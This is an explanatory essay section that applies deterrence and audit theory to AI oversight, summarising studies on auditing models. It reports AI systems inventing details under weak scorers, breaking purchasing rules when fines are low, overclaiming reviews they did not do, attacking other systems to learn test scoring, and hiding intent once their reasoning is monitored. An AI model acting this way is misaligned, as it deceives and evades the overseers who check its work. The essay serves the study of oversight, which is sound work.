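Suppose a company reports an error rate of 0.40 when the true rate is 0.45, and ε is zero. If the report covers 1,000 cases, the allowance is 0.03 and the auditor objects, but if it covers only 100, the allowance is almost 0.10 and the misstatement passes. Burnat and Davidson prove that an auditor who relies on this rule and a fixed timetable either leaves some rounds unchecked or checks every round but can miss a moderate misstatement when there is little evidence.

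Each weakness needs its own remedy. The auditor can deal with thin evidence by objecting to any report based on fewer than 500 cases. To keep a company from knowing the audit dates, the auditor should draw them at random and keep them secret. With four secret dates in 12 rounds, a company that misstates one round has a one-in-three chance of being checked in that round, and a company that misstates four has an 86% chance of being checked in at least one of them. Stepping up the checks after a discrepancy doesn't help if the company knows the regular dates, because the regular checks never find a discrepancy.

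The benchmark can't show how often companies behave this way. Burnat and Davidson chose most of the figures themselves and gave the simulated company no gains or penalties, so the benchmark also can't show whether a larger fine would change the company's behavior.

Customers of an AI company may also want to know whether it runs their queries as promised. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes checking a small random sample of them. If the company cheats on 10% of queries and a check catches only 1% of the cheating it examines, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of at least one catch is

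N = log 0.05 / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000.

The number of checks needed is the same whether the company answers a million queries a day or a billion. It is small because one proven case is enough to expose the company, as with a falsified item in a nuclear inspection. The calculation also assumes no false alarms. If one honest answer in a thousand failed the check, 3,000 checks would produce about three true findings and three false ones.

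### Training one model to audit another

Another question is whether the threat of review affects AI systems at all. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) start from Becker's theory and train two language models, which are programs that generate text, to play an inspection game. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. One model, the *solver*, answers a question, and the other, the *auditor*, decides whether to have the answer checked.

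Their equilibrium closely resembles that of the invented agency and its reporters. Let g be the extra reward that ordinary training gives a persuasive but wrong answer, and F the difference between the solver's reward for a good answer and for a bad one that an audit exposes. The auditor earns b for exposing a bad answer, pays k for each audit and loses a further w if the answer was good. (Agarwal and colleagues use other letters.) Then

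audit rate = g/F

share of bad answers = (k + w)/(b + w).

If w is zero, these formulas match the agency's with a perfect catch rate. Tsebelis's result holds here too, so a heavier penalty for the solver reduces auditing and leaves the share of bad answers unchanged. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that players who adjust gradually, as models in training do, generally won't settle at this equilibrium, so they added a controller that keeps changing the rewards.

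They tested the method on Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a fairly small coding model. The solver received a programming problem and either wrote code or declined. The auditor either let the code pass or wrote a test meant to expose a bug. After each round of training, the controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favoring those that had worked well. The controller gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for an exposed bug, 0.1 for a refusal and −1 for an undetected bug.

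Agarwal and colleagues compared this method with two that trained a solver and an auditor under fixed rewards and one that trained a solver alone. They called any incorrect code a hallucination and measured hallucinations as a share of all responses, including refusals.

| Training method | Hallucination rate at the end |
|---|---|
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards for correctness | 60.8% |
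| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The rate was 61.9% before training with changing rewards, and it ended 52% below the best of the other methods. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it was 56.8%, which is 32% lower than the 84.0% for the pair with fixed rewards for correctness.

Part of this improvement comes from declining to answer, since a solver that always declined would have a hallucination rate of zero. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards declined much more often and solved fewer problems than the one with fixed rewards for correctness. It also scored below the original model on the researchers' own point scale. But the code it did write was more often correct, so declining doesn't explain all of the improvement.

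The experiment gives little support for auditing by itself, since both pairs with fixed rewards ended about where they started. In the main comparisons, no solver trained alone received changing rewards, so the controller may explain more of the gain than the auditor does. Agarwal and colleagues also trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be luck. A wrong program may be an honest error, so the experiment doesn't measure misreporting.

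### Deterrence without a decision

Agarwal and colleagues say that a model is "incentivized" toward a behavior when training makes the behavior more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. They don't claim that their solver anticipates a penalty and compares it with the gain, as Becker's offender does.

Becker's threshold can still apply when g and F are measured in points of reward. Training will then tend to discourage a false answer if d is above g/F.

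Much of the rest of the theory doesn't apply to AI models, however. Announcing a review rate doesn't affect a model that learns only from scores it has already received. Once training stops, reviewing more reports doesn't change the model's behavior unless someone tells it about the reviews. Training also rewards every falsehood that reviewers miss, so a low catch rate makes those falsehoods more common.

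In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models (1 to 2 billion parameters) with two automatic scorers that could not check facts. Training with the scorer that favored confident detail raised the share of tests in which models invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies from 83–95% to 97–100%. Models trained with the scorer that favored displays of diligence invented much less but left most factual questions unanswered.

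Wang and colleagues also tested Becker's claim that a penalty's deterrent effect depends only on its size multiplied by its probability. During training they audited a random share of answers. An audit replaced the scorer's mark with one from a more reliable scorer and imposed a fine if the first mark had been far too generous. They then asked other models to compare the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training.

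| Share of answers audited | Size of fine | How often judges preferred the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | About 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

The expected fine is the same in the last three rows, so Becker's rule predicts the same result in each. But rare large fines had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that a few heavily fined answers dominated each adjustment and made training erratic. This resembles the finding that certainty deters people more than severity does, but the proposed cause has nothing to do with attitudes to risk.

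More frequent audits also gave the model more reliable marks, which may explain some of the improvement. Auditing 5% of answers without a fine raised the figure to 68.0%. Wang and colleagues did not test auditing 20% without a fine, where better marks would presumably have had a larger effect.

### Telling a model that it may be audited

A model can also read about audits in its instructions. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation covered purchases over $1,000 and, in its strictest wording, required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. In some versions, the instructions also described how likely an audit was and how large the fine would be.

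| Stated chance of an audit | Stated fine | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | $2,400 | 1.00 |
| "Possible" | $4,800 | 0.50 |
| "Likely" | $7,200 | 0.33 |

A risk-neutral buyer would break the rule when the fine was smallest and obey it when the fine was largest. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came close to this when the instructions phrased the rule as a command, complying in 34% of trials with the smallest fine and in all of them with the largest. But it also complied in every trial when the instructions mentioned no penalty, which Becker's model doesn't predict. Some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, almost always complied with the command, whatever the penalty. When the instructions merely stated that a regulation existed, mentioning a weak penalty lowered compliance in half of the models.

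Okamoto and colleagues conclude that stating a fine can make a prohibited act seem allowed for a fee. Alternatively, a model told nothing about enforcement may assume it is strict, and reading that an audit is "unlikely" may correct this assumption. Becker's rational offender would react the same way. The experiment can't separate the effects of the audit's probability and the fine, because both rose together. The company would also have paid the fine, so the results show how a model treats a risk to its employer.

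When the instructions mentioned that a similar company had been fined, compliance under the weak penalty rose from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini. Shimshack and Ward suggested that regulators could influence firms in much the same way.

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. A checker can test each rating by changing that part several times and measuring how often the answer changes. The model then receives a penalty proportional to the square of the difference between its rating and that frequency.

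Suppose the true influence is 0.5 and the checker makes three changes. The count varies by chance, so even an honest claim has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.5/3, or 0.083, when checked. If the checker looks only at parts that the model calls important, a claim of 0 is never checked and so never penalized. If the checker chooses parts without regard to the claims, a false claim of 0 has an expected penalty of 0.333 when checked, so honesty is better. Zhang and colleagues prove that choosing even a small share of checks this way makes honesty better than claiming that nothing mattered. The random minimum described earlier for risk scores serves the same purpose.

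In one experiment, five commercial models switched almost perfectly between hiding influences and reporting them honestly as the audit rule changed. But their instructions spelled out the payoffs, which made it easy to pick the better option. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a model will report when nobody lists the payoffs.

Expecting a review doesn't always restrain an AI system. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) analyzes a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents taking a test attacked another company's systems, mostly to learn about the scoring, even though they expected a check on how they had done the test. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that a review rate high enough to deter a company will also restrain an AI system, and has more reason to check the system's work before anyone relies on it.

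### Logs and written reasoning as records

An AI system's work is easier to check than a person's in one respect, because the software that runs the system can log every file the system opens and every command it issues. This logging happens in real time. The operator can keep the log where the system can't change it and compare it with the final report item by item.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) made this comparison for *agents*, models that carry out tasks in many steps. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. So between 40% and 65% of all runs must have ended this way.

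A program can check the log to see whether an agent opened each file, so an overseer can easily review every report for false claims of having opened files. The review probability is then 1, and the catch rate should be close to 1. The log can't show whether the agent examined a file properly, but planted defects can help test this. The agents that overclaimed were more likely to miss these defects than agents that had opened every file.

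It is less clear whether these reports count as misreports, because a misreport is one its author knows to be false. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) argues that factual accuracy alone can't establish honesty. An overseer that mainly wants correct reports can have the work redone without deciding whether the author knew the report was false.

Logs become harder to use when several agents share a task. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government publication, no single log then contains all the reasoning behind a decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) states that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. Even with a complete record, the catch rate may therefore be low because reviewers run out of time.

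Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Because the reporter writes this text, it resembles a company's working notes more than a log. Reasoning that contradicts the report is good evidence of a falsehood, but reasoning that agrees with it is only weak evidence that the report is true, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined the model's actions. The reasoning is more dependable for tasks that a model can't solve without writing down certain steps.

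Okamoto and colleagues measured how often models' written reasoning revealed a violation. The reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of the 6,743 purchases that broke it. The share of violations in which it never mentioned the rule ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% across models, and the two models with the highest shares were among the four that complied most often. Even when a model rarely breaks the rule, its remaining violations may therefore be hard to find. Written reasoning may also reveal fewer violations in other settings, since these models had no obvious reason to hide what they were doing.

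Penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less reliable as evidence. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which training a model against a monitor of its reasoning taught the model to hide its intent. An overseer that wants honest written reasoning should therefore be wary of penalizing its content during training, but can still use it to investigate a report.

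Researchers have also tried to detect lies from a model's internal calculations. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained a separate detector for each of four models, using 5,000 to 5,400 transcripts per model, labeled for honest answers and lies. In one set of transcripts, an answer counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right. Such lies serve the same purpose as planted errors, but the result may not apply to falsehoods the model was not told to produce.

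Anyone can examine the internal values of these four models because their developers released them. Auditors of a closed model would need the developer's permission or a legal right of access. The access auditors get under the Illinois law and the EU AI Act will therefore also affect how well they can check a model's reports about itself.
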